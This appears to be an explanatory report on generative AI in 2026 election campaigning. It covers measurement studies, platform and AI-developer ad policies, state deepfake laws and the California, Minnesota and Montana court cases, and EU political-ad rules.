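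The error rate from the test therefore can't apply to the campaign images. The test included only 170 real images, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 16%, but even the low end of that range is above 6.1%. Campaign photographs of handshakes and yard signs may be easier to recognise as real than the pictures ordinary users post about an election. Some of the test labels may also have been wrong, because the earlier study used an AI model to classify images.

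Nobody knows how often the detector was wrong about campaign images. The true share of AI images among those candidates posted could range from almost zero, if nearly all the flagged images were real, to about 9%, if none were and the detector missed a third of the AI images. The paper describes its measures as a lower bound on actual AI use, but the image figure isn't one, because an unknown number of the flagged images may be real. Testing the detector on a few hundred campaign images of known origin would narrow the range greatly.

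The same uncertainty affects the 505 posts without a disclosure. Some may show real photographs, which candidates have no reason to label, so there may be fewer than 505 undisclosed uses of AI. The finding still suggests that labels are rare. If only 50 of the images were AI-generated and none had a label, the underlying rate of labelling would probably be below 6%.

Changes over time are somewhat more reliable than levels, because a constant error rate can't produce an increase. The researchers' combined score for text and images, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025 for candidates for state houses of representatives. However, nearly every state elected legislators in 2024, while only two held regular legislative elections in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect which states voted.

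Comparisons between candidates are also informative, as long as the detectors work equally well on both groups. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, which is consistent with the idea that AI helps campaigns with less staff, although challengers may simply post more graphics that are misclassified as AI. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats. Compared with Wesleyan's split of 81% to 12%, this small gap suggests that the parties differ much more in their willingness to put synthetic video in ads than in their everyday use of AI. However, the two datasets cover different years, and random detection errors tend to shrink real differences.

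### Whether state laws made a difference

Gueorguieva and colleagues report three results about state laws on AI in elections. One is a straightforward comparison with candidates in states without a law, in which candidates scored about 6% higher for AI content in states that required disclosure and about 15% higher in states that prohibited deceptive content. This is probably because states that already had a lot of AI content were quicker to legislate, since a ban is unlikely to increase AI use.

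The researchers then compared candidates within the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for the year. Across all offices, they found no clear association between the laws and the use of AI content. Federal candidates used modestly less AI content when a law applied, while candidates for state and municipal office showed no detectable difference. But the estimates for federal and state candidates were similar (−0.035 and −0.026 on a transformed scale), so the data don't establish that the laws affect only federal candidates.

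The federal result is also weaker than it looks. A before-and-after comparison needs candidates from the same state in both periods, but only 18 of the roughly 950 federal candidates in the study ran in a year other than 2024. The result therefore depends almost entirely on a few special elections. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

A null result would also not mean that the laws had failed. Most of them target deceptive content, but the detectors flag any AI-written text, including a paragraph about road repairs, so a law could eliminate every deepfake in a state without visibly changing these scores.

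### Text messages from chatbots

None of these counts include AI systems that text voters. Deseret News reported in May that chatbots were giving voters candidates' talking points in private messages. These conversations are hard to count because, unlike television ads, they leave no public record, only copies on the voter's phone and the vendor's server.

The available numbers come from companies with a service to sell. Convos and Vector Political say they had between 30,000 and 40,000 conversations in total. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed those figures, and the companies have an incentive to define a conversation broadly.

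Campaign spending records provide a little independent evidence. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates, in federal races and in four states with usable records, who had reported paying for AI tools. Most of the tools were for outreach or logistics, and the most common vendors were Prompt.io (18 candidates) and Calltime AI (17). Only four candidates had paid for a tool that generates images or other media. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129, as one would expect if campaigns mainly use AI to contact people and organise work. However, spending records don't include free tools or any AI that a consultant uses on a candidate's behalf.

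### Indonesia, India and Europe

Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly individual examples. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party made an AI video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorses the party's candidates. Golkar's deputy chairman posted it on X. Jackson notes that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards. The video is a deepfake by most definitions, but it used Suharto's authority without needing to deceive anyone, since hardly anyone could have believed that he had recorded it.

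In India's election that spring, AI-made memes spread through WhatsApp. A trader in Jaipur told Jackson that friends had forwarded them to him. These private messages are neither paid ads nor public posts, so a tally like Wesleyan's would miss nearly all of them. Spending is a sensible measure in a country where campaigns buy billions of dollars' worth of airtime, but it would be much less useful where supporters distribute the material themselves.

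A report by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it examined in 2024, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The finding predates the video tools that American campaigns were using two years later. It also concerns signs of influence, which are much harder to observe than the content itself.

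### Why the results can't show whether the ads worked

Talarico won his Senate race, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) concludes in the headline that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The claim about voters may be true, but the election results don't support it.

Measuring the effect of the AI ads in Texas would require comparing the result with what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they irritated voters or gave him a good subject for his own ads. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, total spending on the race in the four weeks to 25 October was about $185 million, of which some 30% favoured him. The AI ads were one factor in the race, along with other spending, the candidates and the national mood.

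Even across many races, it is hard to separate the effect of AI ads from the national mood, because Republicans sponsored most of the ads and had a bad year. Suppose the national mood set every Republican back 5 percentage points and AI ads won back 1. Republicans who used the ads would still have done 4 points worse than in a neutral year, so the ads would appear to have failed even though they helped. In a good year for Republicans, ineffective ads would appear to have worked. The same problem applies to the Wisconsin court race, where the side with the chatbot won easily.

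Comparing Republicans who used AI with Republicans who didn't would at least remove the difference between the parties. But campaigns choose whether to use AI, so the two groups may still differ in other ways. A losing candidate may risk a provocative deepfake, which would make such ads appear to hurt the candidates who run them. A rich campaign may run more ads of every kind, including AI-generated ones.

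The likely effects are also too small to detect in a vote total. Allcott and colleagues' best estimate for American social media ads in 2020 was 0.35 net votes per 1,000 showings, and they could not rule out an effect of zero. At that rate, the 1.4 million Facebook showings of Citizens for Sanity's ads would have moved the margin by about 490 votes, in a state where millions of people vote.

Some AI videos may have aims other than winning local votes. FiftyPlusOne speculates that those supporting Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles served mainly to excite online influencers who already liked him. That can bring in donations and followers from across the country, which a candidate can consider a success even after losing the election.

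According to *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), the companies that make AI ads are collecting data that will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. Without a randomized control group, those data can't show whether an ad changed any votes.

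## What ad platforms and AI developers forbid or require

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube will run a deepfake of a sponsor's opponent if the sponsor discloses the deepfake. X accepts political ads and has no AI disclosure rule of its own, while TikTok refuses paid political ads. Some AI developers forbid all campaign work, and others forbid only deceptive uses.

Companies rewrite these rules often. The table is based on Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* as it stood in late November 2026, Google's *Political content* from June 2026, X's *Political Content* from July 2026 and TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections*, last updated in October 2025. The AI requirements for the ads TikTok does accept come from its *Misleading and false content* (2025). Google, a major seller of streaming ads, applies the same policy to YouTube ads on television screens and to Display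 & Video 360, its tool for buying ad space across many sites and apps.

| | Meta | Google and YouTube | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes political ads? | Yes, but not in the EU | Yes in the US and UK, but not in the EU, Brazil and several other countries | Campaign ads in 14 countries, including the US and UK | No |
| Who must verify their identity? | Anyone advertising about elections, politics or social issues, except approved news publishers | Anyone running election ads | Anyone campaigning for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | Governments and election authorities, which may buy a few kinds of ad |
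| When must the advertiser declare AI? | When outside AI tools realistically show something that did not happen | When synthetic or altered content misrepresents realistic people or events | Only when the law requires it | When AI has significantly changed any ad |
| Who applies the label? | Meta | Google on the main video formats, the sponsor elsewhere | The sponsor, if the law requires a label | The advertiser |
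| Penalty | Meta rejects the ad and may punish repeat offenders | Google may suspend the account after at least seven days' warning | X may stop the ads, withdraw certification or suspend the account | TikTok rejects or restricts the ad |

Meta and Google stopped running political ads in the EU because of a new EU law. In the United States, neither accepts ads about state or local elections in Washington state, and Google also refuses them in Maryland.

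### What sponsors have to declare

Meta used to require disclosure of realistic material that someone had "digitally created or altered" to show a real person saying or doing something they hadn't. In 2026, in the same revision that introduced automatic detection, Meta replaced those words with "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools". The old wording arguably covered edits like the one to the invented state senator's recording, but the new wording doesn't, because trimming a clip doesn't require generative AI.

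Meta's rule for unpaid posts may be stricter on this point. In February, Meta (2026) told users that they must disclose any photorealistic video or realistic audio that they had "digitally created or altered". The trimmed clip could therefore need a disclosure when a supporter posts it but not when a campaign runs it as an ad. The unpaid rule does not mention still images, so a fake photograph like the one Greg Abbott posted of Talarico would not need a disclosure as an unpaid Facebook post, though it would as an ad.

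Google has kept the broader wording, "synthetic or digitally altered", but exempts changes that make no difference to the ad's claims, such as resizing a picture or correcting red eyes. Its rule applies only to "election ads", which in the United States are ads that feature a federal or state politician or candidate, a party, or a state ballot measure. Read literally, this definition leaves out mayors. A paid deepfake of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, would need no election ad verification or declaration unless it also featured a party or a federal or state politician or candidate. The rule also wouldn't apply to an issue ad about hospital funding that named no politician. Meta's rule covers candidates for any public office, as well as social issues.

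YouTube's separate rule for uploaded videos partly fills this gap. It requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, whether or not it is political, and in May 2026 YouTube began using software to detect AI content that creators had not disclosed.

X's policy doesn't require advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Its *Political Ad Advertising Terms and Conditions* require advertisers to follow every law on disclaimers and labelling, and to cover X's costs if someone brings a claim over their ads. X forbids false or misleading content in political ads, but all its examples concern the voting process, such as wrong information about how to vote, so it is unclear how X would treat a lie about a candidate.

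### Where the label goes

Sponsors who write their own disclaimers often put them where few people will see them. The Texas Tribune describes a video by Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, that includes deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. A narrator doesn't explain until the very end that the video is a parody made with AI.

Under Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), sponsors tick a box to declare synthetic content, and Google adds the label to ads in mobile feeds, Shorts and videos, including those on television screens. For other formats, sponsors must write their own disclosure that viewers are likely to notice.

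Meta also adds a label when a sponsor declares that an ad uses AI. If the sponsor doesn't declare it but Meta's software detects it, the information appears under "About this ad", which viewers open from a three-dot menu. If many viewers miss disclaimers on the ad itself, very few will open a menu to look for one. Automatic detection is therefore more useful to journalists and rival campaigns than to voters. But it does make it riskier for sponsors not to declare AI, because Meta rejects ads when it decides that they should have.

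### Rules that matter without mentioning AI

Google probably limits AI-tailored advertising more through its targeting rules than through its AI rules. Advertisers may choose an audience for an election ad only by location, age, gender and the subject of the page or video. A campaign could generate fifty versions of an ad, but Google gives it no way to send each one to a different personality type. X also allows targeting by interests, by similarity to an account's followers, and by "custom audiences" built from advertisers' own data. Its terms forbid using political beliefs for such targeting only where the law forbids it.

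Meta blocks new political ads in the final week of a US campaign because, it says, there may be too little time to contest new claims. This guards against a last-minute lie better than any label could. However, an ad can keep running if at least one person saw it before the deadline. Practitioners quoted Chen and colleagues a price of $50 per thousand showings, or five cents each. At that price, a sponsor could show fifty versions once each for $2.50, wait to see how the race develops, and put its whole budget behind the nastiest one on the final weekend. The rule does force the sponsor to reveal the ad early in Meta's ad library, but opponents would still have to spot it among more than 18 million US entries.

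### What the makers of AI tools forbid

AI developers can refuse to let their tools be used to make political ads. The broadest bans cover all campaign material, true or false. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, which on its face rules out even an honest fundraising email. The 2024 terms of Midjourney, an image generator, prohibited making images for political campaigns. Anthropic dropped a similar ban in a revision that took effect in September 2025, because the ban had also hindered policy research and ordinary political writing. Google's general policy on generative AI, from December 2024, did not ban campaign material, and neither did the terms of Llama 4, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that Meta released in 2025.

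Bans on impersonation are more common, but their conditions differ. OpenAI's 2025 policies prohibited using someone's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Llama's terms also required consent or a legal right. Google prohibited impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so a clear label could make an impersonation acceptable.

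Anthropic's 2025 revision kept a ban on voter and campaign targeting. Trent Wisecup, the consultant who has Claude grade his scripts, seems to comply, but he might not if he asked Claude to rewrite a script for each voter on a list. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allowed general persuasive political content but not content meant to manipulate particular individuals or groups. ChatGPT could therefore write a stump speech even for a user who was breaking OpenAI's usage policies by using it in a campaign.

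OpenAI's general ban on campaigning covers automated outreach, such as a chatbot that texts voters. Anthropic instead requires chatbots that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI. This requirement is light, because disclosure did not make Chen and colleagues' chatbot less persuasive.

These terms can do little about open-weight models. Once a sponsor has downloaded one, its developer can't see what the sponsor asks for or cut off access. Sponsors who switch to these models also lose little persuasive power, at least in written messages.

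### Safeguards built into the tools

Some developers also build in technical limits. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes extra protections at Google to limit the creation of misleading election images. Google also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark, to AI-generated media, and people can ask Gemini, Search or Chrome whether AI made a picture. A positive answer is good evidence that AI made it, but a negative answer is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a sponsor can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

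Google gave no figures for how often these protections work. After the 2024 election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused over 250,000 requests in a month for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three other leading politicians. Many people tried, but the figure doesn't measure how many succeeded by rewording the request or using another tool. In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow images of adult public figures, who can opt out.

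Companies that sell both ads and AI tools have sometimes set stricter rules for the tools than for the ads. In November 2023, Meta barred political advertisers from using its own generative AI software but agreed to run ads made with other AI tools if sponsors disclosed the use of AI, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Google blocked AI-generated ads containing political keywords the same month, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*.

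### One deepfake under all the rules

Suppose in October 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee had wanted to run its March deepfake of James Talarico reciting his old posts, with the same small "AI-generated" notice in a corner.

| Platform | As a paid ad | As an unpaid post |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Allowed if the committee declares the AI | Allowed if the committee declares the AI |
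| YouTube | Allowed if the committee declares the AI | Allowed if the committee declares the AI, but Talarico can ask YouTube to remove it |
| X | Allowed unless X considers it misleading | Allowed unless X expects it to cause widespread confusion |
| TikTok | Forbidden | Needs a label, and forbidden if TikTok considers it misleading |

Meta's rules require the committee to disclose this ad even though Talarico wrote the posts himself. The rules cover realistic depictions of events that didn't happen, as well as things a person "did not say", and he never sat down to film this. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the fake Talarico also adds "So true. So true." after one of the posts. Unless he wrote that too, the ad also shows him saying something he did not say.

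Google's exemption for inconsequential changes gives the committee a slightly better argument. It could argue that the ad claims Talarico wrote the posts, which is true however the ad presents them. But Google's examples of what sponsors must declare include content that makes a person appear to say or do something they didn't, so the committee would still have to tick the box. The committee's own small notice would not replace that declaration on either platform.

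On X, the committee would need certification, which takes one to three business days according to X's *Political content FAQs*. X would leave labeling to state law. Its decision on the ad would depend on whether it considered genuine words in a fake recording misleading, and its policy gives little guidance on that.

If the committee posts the clip without paying, it no longer needs to verify its identity or add a "Paid for by" line. The clip does not enter an ad library, and Meta's final-week block doesn't apply. Meta and YouTube still require an AI disclosure. YouTube's label would be fairly prominent, appearing directly below the player, or on top of the video in Shorts. Google lets candidates ask for AI imagery of themselves to be removed from YouTube, according to Richardson, but a request doesn't guarantee removal.

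X's rule for unpaid posts is much looser. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) allowed the company to label or remove deceptively altered media that was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues. X later moved this into a broader "Authenticity" policy without changing the language, according to its *California Terms of Service Report*, and PiunikaWeb (2025) found a similar ban on X's help page that November. Social Media Today reported that in early 2026 X was testing a label for AI posts but did not require people to use it. A disclosure rule introduced that March covered only videos of armed conflict by creators who share in X's ad revenue, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), so it would not apply to a fake video of a Senate candidate.

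Of the four, only TikTok states plainly that a label may not be enough. Writing about South Africa's local elections in October, TikTok (2026) required labels on all realistic AI content and promised to act against misleading AI content "even if labelled". The committee could fairly reply that the words were genuine. TikTok's rules have also changed over time. In 2024 it prohibited only certain false portrayals of public figures, such as fake endorsements (TikTok, 2024). By the following year it had a wider ban on misleading content about matters of public importance, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*. It brought in new guidelines on 24 September 2026, as Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) recorded in advance. Since January 2026 TikTok has also had a separate American operator with its own terms, as Duong and Naidu (2026) explain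 in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, so a promise made to South African voters may not describe exactly how the American company would treat Talarico.

The committee's choice of tool also matters. OpenAI's 2025 policies would have prohibited the clip as campaign material and probably also as an unauthorised likeness. Google's would have been less strict if the committee clearly disclosed the impersonation, but small type in a corner is a poor way to do that. If the committee used a downloadable video model, no provider could have refused to generate the clip.

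### Why platforms leave the truth to voters

The main argument for permissive rules is that a private company shouldn't decide which political claims people may hear. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2019 speech at Georgetown University that voters should be able to judge politicians' words for themselves. Meta still presents its election rules as a way to protect free expression. An AI label suits this view because Meta only has to decide how the video was made, not whether it was fair to use Talarico's old posts.

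The argument for leaving misleading political ads up is serious, because a company that removed them would have to rule on thousands of half-truths about taxes and crime, and the losing side would accuse it of bias each time. But voters can't judge a politician's words for themselves if the words come from a deepfake and the politician never said them.

A platform can also let politicians post whatever they like but decline to sell them an audience. When Twitter banned political ads in 2019, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that political reach "should be earned, not bought". Hundreds of Facebook employees made a similar argument in an open letter to Zuckerberg that year, writing that free speech and paid speech are not the same thing. TikTok takes roughly this approach, though it gives a vaguer reason, that political ads don't fit "the TikTok experience". TheBlaze's *X to run political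 ads again, reversing Twitter’s 2019 ban* reports that Twitter, now X, reversed its ban after Elon Musk took over.

A ban on political ads hurts little-known candidates. A famous incumbent can reach many people with a single post, while a first-time candidate for a state assembly may have 200 followers and no other way to reach the district. A ban also doesn't cover unpaid deepfakes, which can spread widely if they are funny or outrageous enough.

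Critics doubt that labels and voluntary rules are enough. When Meta announced its disclosure rule, one critic told Fortune (2023) that the public also needed federal regulation. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers don't seem to stop false ads from persuading people. The experiments with warnings on deepfakes mostly support Schiff, though some warnings did weaken the deepfakes' effect.

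Meta and X have also replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. On Meta, a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. That makes it hard to publish a note on whether Talarico is a radical. Contributors would probably agree more easily that Talarico never recorded the video, since that is a matter of fact and the committee admits it, but the note would help only if it appeared before most people had watched the clip.

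## Laws on AI political ads and the court rulings on them

American law lets platforms run or refuse most AI political ads. The First Amendment restrains governments but not companies, so Meta can require an AI label even where a state can't. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also generally protects platforms from lawsuits when they remove objectionable material in good faith. The rules on Facebook and YouTube are therefore mostly voluntary, and California lost in court when it tried to make similar rules compulsory.

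### Disclaimers and bans in the states

By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Counts vary depending on which laws they include, and this one is broad because it includes laws that let people sue over the use of their face or voice in any context.

Most of these laws require a disclaimer. California's AB 2355, for example, makes political committees state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata. A smaller group of states, including Texas, Maryland and Minnesota, prohibit deceptive deepfakes.

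Both kinds of law usually cover only "materially deceptive" content, meaning realistic material that shows someone doing or saying something they did not. Most would not require a label on an ad showing a vampire called Taxula, or on an AI-written attack ad read aloud by a human actor. Many apply only in a set period before an election, typically 60 to 120 days. The Senate Republicans' March deepfake of James Talarico came almost eight months before the general election, far outside such a window.

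In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but in Maryland only the state can take legal action. Penalties range from small fines to prison, but a lawsuit filed in October is unlikely to end before the November election. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no clear association between these laws and how much AI content candidates published.

### What federal law covers

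No federal rule deals specifically with AI in election ads. Shapanka complains in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns must instead work with "outdated rules written for other problems".

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write a rule on deepfakes. It announced instead that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban prohibits a candidate from posing as an opponent's campaign to damage it. The ban is poorly suited to a deepfake that a sponsor runs under its own name, as the Senate Republicans did.

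The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, ruled in February 2024 that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent in advance. That July it proposed making television and radio stations announce when a political ad contained AI-generated content. It never adopted the proposal, which would not have covered social media ads.

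The pending Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in 2025. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and any successor will face the free-speech objections that have already defeated several state laws.

Broadcasters have less freedom than platforms to refuse political ads. Under Section 315 of the Communications Act, a station may not censor a candidate's ad, and in exchange nobody can sue the station for defamation over what the candidate says in it. Candidates for federal office also have a right to buy a reasonable amount of airtime. A Texas station would almost certainly have had to run Ken Paxton's ad about Talarico rewriting Genesis, even if it thought the ad was unfair. It could have turned down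 the Citizens for Sanity ads, because the rule doesn't protect outside groups.

Online platforms have no such duty to candidates, so Meta could refuse Paxton's ad. But broadcast and cable still receive most US political ad money, and broadcast stations cannot apply a truthfulness policy to candidates' ads.

### What happened to the New Hampshire caller

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone voting in November. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had done work for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted he was behind the calls and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Phillips' campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

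The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September for faking the caller ID, which displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He could have been fined for this even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its callers more carefully.

State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. He argued, as part of his defence, that the primary hardly mattered because the national party had refused to recognise it.

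Investigators needed only weeks to find the culprit, but the rest of the enforcement came long after the vote. The fine may also go unpaid, because the FCC can't collect it itself and has to rely on the Justice Department to sue. The settlement with Lingo may do more good than the fine, since a phone company has a business to protect and can block the next such caller.

### California and the Harris parody

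The leading cases all arose from a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published on 26 July 2024. In this mock campaign ad, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her a "deep state puppet". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label, and it gained more than 100 million views. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, said such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills targeting such material. Kohls sued minutes later, according to his lawyers' account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

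AB 2839 targeted the people who make and share such content. It prohibited realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, along with some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue for damages. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer.

Judge John Mendez blocked the law temporarily in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he first noted that the law allowed lawsuits over deepfakes that made a candidate look bad, but not over ones that made the same candidate look heroic. American courts call this viewpoint discrimination and are extremely hostile to it.

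The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and is using the means that restrict speech least. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned the New Hampshire robocall as a real example of the danger. But the state did not meet the second requirement, because it already had laws on defamation and privacy and had not shown that counter-speech, such as fact-checks and replies, would be inadequate.

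This part of the ruling is the most open to dispute. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two solutions already in use: Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and Grok, xAI's chatbot. The experiment with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma partly supports California's position, because fact-checks did not repair either politician's reputation. But the state had the burden of proof, and a few experiments with mixed results would hardly have been enough to show that every less restrictive remedy fails.

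Mendez also found the law too vague to obey. He imagined an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please her supporters and appal everyone else. Nobody can know before the election, and perhaps not after it, whether such a video harms her electoral prospects. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video that had led to the lawsuit, the lawyer took no position.

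The law also required a disclaimer on satire, in a size that would have filled the screen on many of Kohls's videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". That is plainly true of a label that fills the screen and less obvious for a small line at the bottom, but he also thought it made little sense to single out satirists for labels when other fakes could do more damage.

His order stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs, who include the satirical site The Babylon Bee. It doesn't formally protect anyone else, but others could cite the ruling if California pursued them.

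### Why Section 230 defeated California's platform law

California's other law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the worst material within 72 hours. The removal requirement applied for 120 days before an election, and the labelling requirement for six months. Candidates and officials could go to court to enforce these requirements.

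X and the video site Rumble argued that Section 230 forbids such a law, because deciding whether to keep, remove or label a user's post is what a publisher does. Mendez agreed. "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged", he said from the bench, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. Because Section 230 was enough to decide the case, Mendez didn't rule on whether the law also violated the companies' free-speech rights.

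The plaintiffs also made a practical argument in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026). Rumble receives 12,000 hours of new video a day, and it says it knows of no software that can tell whether a video is materially deceptive. Its staff would have to find out what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections had really said. The burden was smaller than this suggests, because platforms had to remove a video only after someone reported it, though they then had to look for copies as well. But a platform could end up in court under this law for wrongly leaving a video up and risks little by taking one down, so a nervous company would delete a lot of lawful criticism.

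California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, which includes practically every platform. The state appealed in September 2025, and the other side filed its reply in March 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, not Mendez's ruling on AB 2839. The appeals court had issued no publicly reported decision by early December 2026.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's criminal ban on election deepfakes is still in force. It applies to anyone who knows, or has good reason to know, that something is a deepfake and spreads it within 90 days of an election, without the consent of the person shown, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the ban to other periods, including the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and added a rule that candidates who break the law lose their nomination or office.

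Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. They lost the first stage of the case, but no judge decided whether the ban is constitutional. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from facing a real threat of harm. The ban covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real, and Kohls labels his as parody. Franson did have standing, but she had voted for the law and had waited 16 months before asking the court to suspend it.

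The two states' laws therefore treated the same video quite differently. In California, Kohls's label did not protect him because the law required a larger one. In Minnesota, the label put his post outside the ban, while Franson's repost of the clip was arguably a crime. WashU Law describes Minnesota's ban as applying with or without disclosure. But after this ruling, a sponsor who labels a video clearly enough has a decent argument that it isn't a deepfake under the law, though a faint "AI-generated" in the corner is unlikely to be enough.

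Minnesota also damaged its own case on counter-speech. It submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, an academic expert, who concluded that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited an article that ChatGPT had made up. The judge threw out the entire declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

X sued separately in 2025, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment and Section 230. Judge Laura Provinzino paused the constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal was pending but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected that claim for lack of standing, because the ban requires an intent to injure a candidate or sway an election and X had presented itself as a neutral host. MediaPost's *Judge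 Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her description of X as "agnostic about a user's motivation".

X's argument that it merely hosts other people's posts weakened its right to challenge the law, because a company that only hosts posts has less to fear from it. X has since amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version on the same grounds, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Kohls and Franson's lawsuit is on hold in case the court decides to coordinate it with X's.

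### Which laws might survive

A legislature that copied California's AB 2839 and added a clear exemption for satire would probably still lose in court. Wiley Rein attributes the defeats of AB 2839 and a similar law in Hawaii to their lack of such an exemption, but that explanation is too narrow for California, where Mendez objected just as strongly to the law's vagueness and its one-sided treatment of criticism.

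Courts can also block disclaimer laws. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana's law against undisclosed AI in political ads, according to Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*. She ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The problem was again viewpoint discrimination. The state "Wrote Criticism Into the Offense", according to the headline of Manney (2026), *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*.

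A disclaimer rule that applied equally to flattering and hostile ads would be more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court has upheld mandatory "Paid for by" lines on political ads, and an AI notice on a paid ad looks fairly similar. Mendez rejected that comparison for satirists' videos, but the case did not involve California's AB 2355, which covers political committees' ads.

Mendez himself suggested some narrower bans. A state could prohibit provably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually interferes with voting. It could also allow only the candidates who are harmed to sue. Such a law might well cover the New Hampshire robocall, but it would mostly not cover the Talarico deepfakes, which attacked his views and gave no instructions about voting. The bans most likely to survive in court would therefore not apply to the typical AI attack ad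 of 2026.

### Why Meta and Google left the European market

The European Union regulates all political ads, whether or not they use AI. Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label showing who sponsored it, which election or law it concerns, and whether the sponsor targeted it. A linked notice must give further details, including what the sponsor paid and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad.

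The EU's limits on online targeting are stricter than anything in US law. A sponsor may use personal data only if the person provided it directly and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The rules also forbid profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnicity. In the last three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about it. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of their annual turnover.

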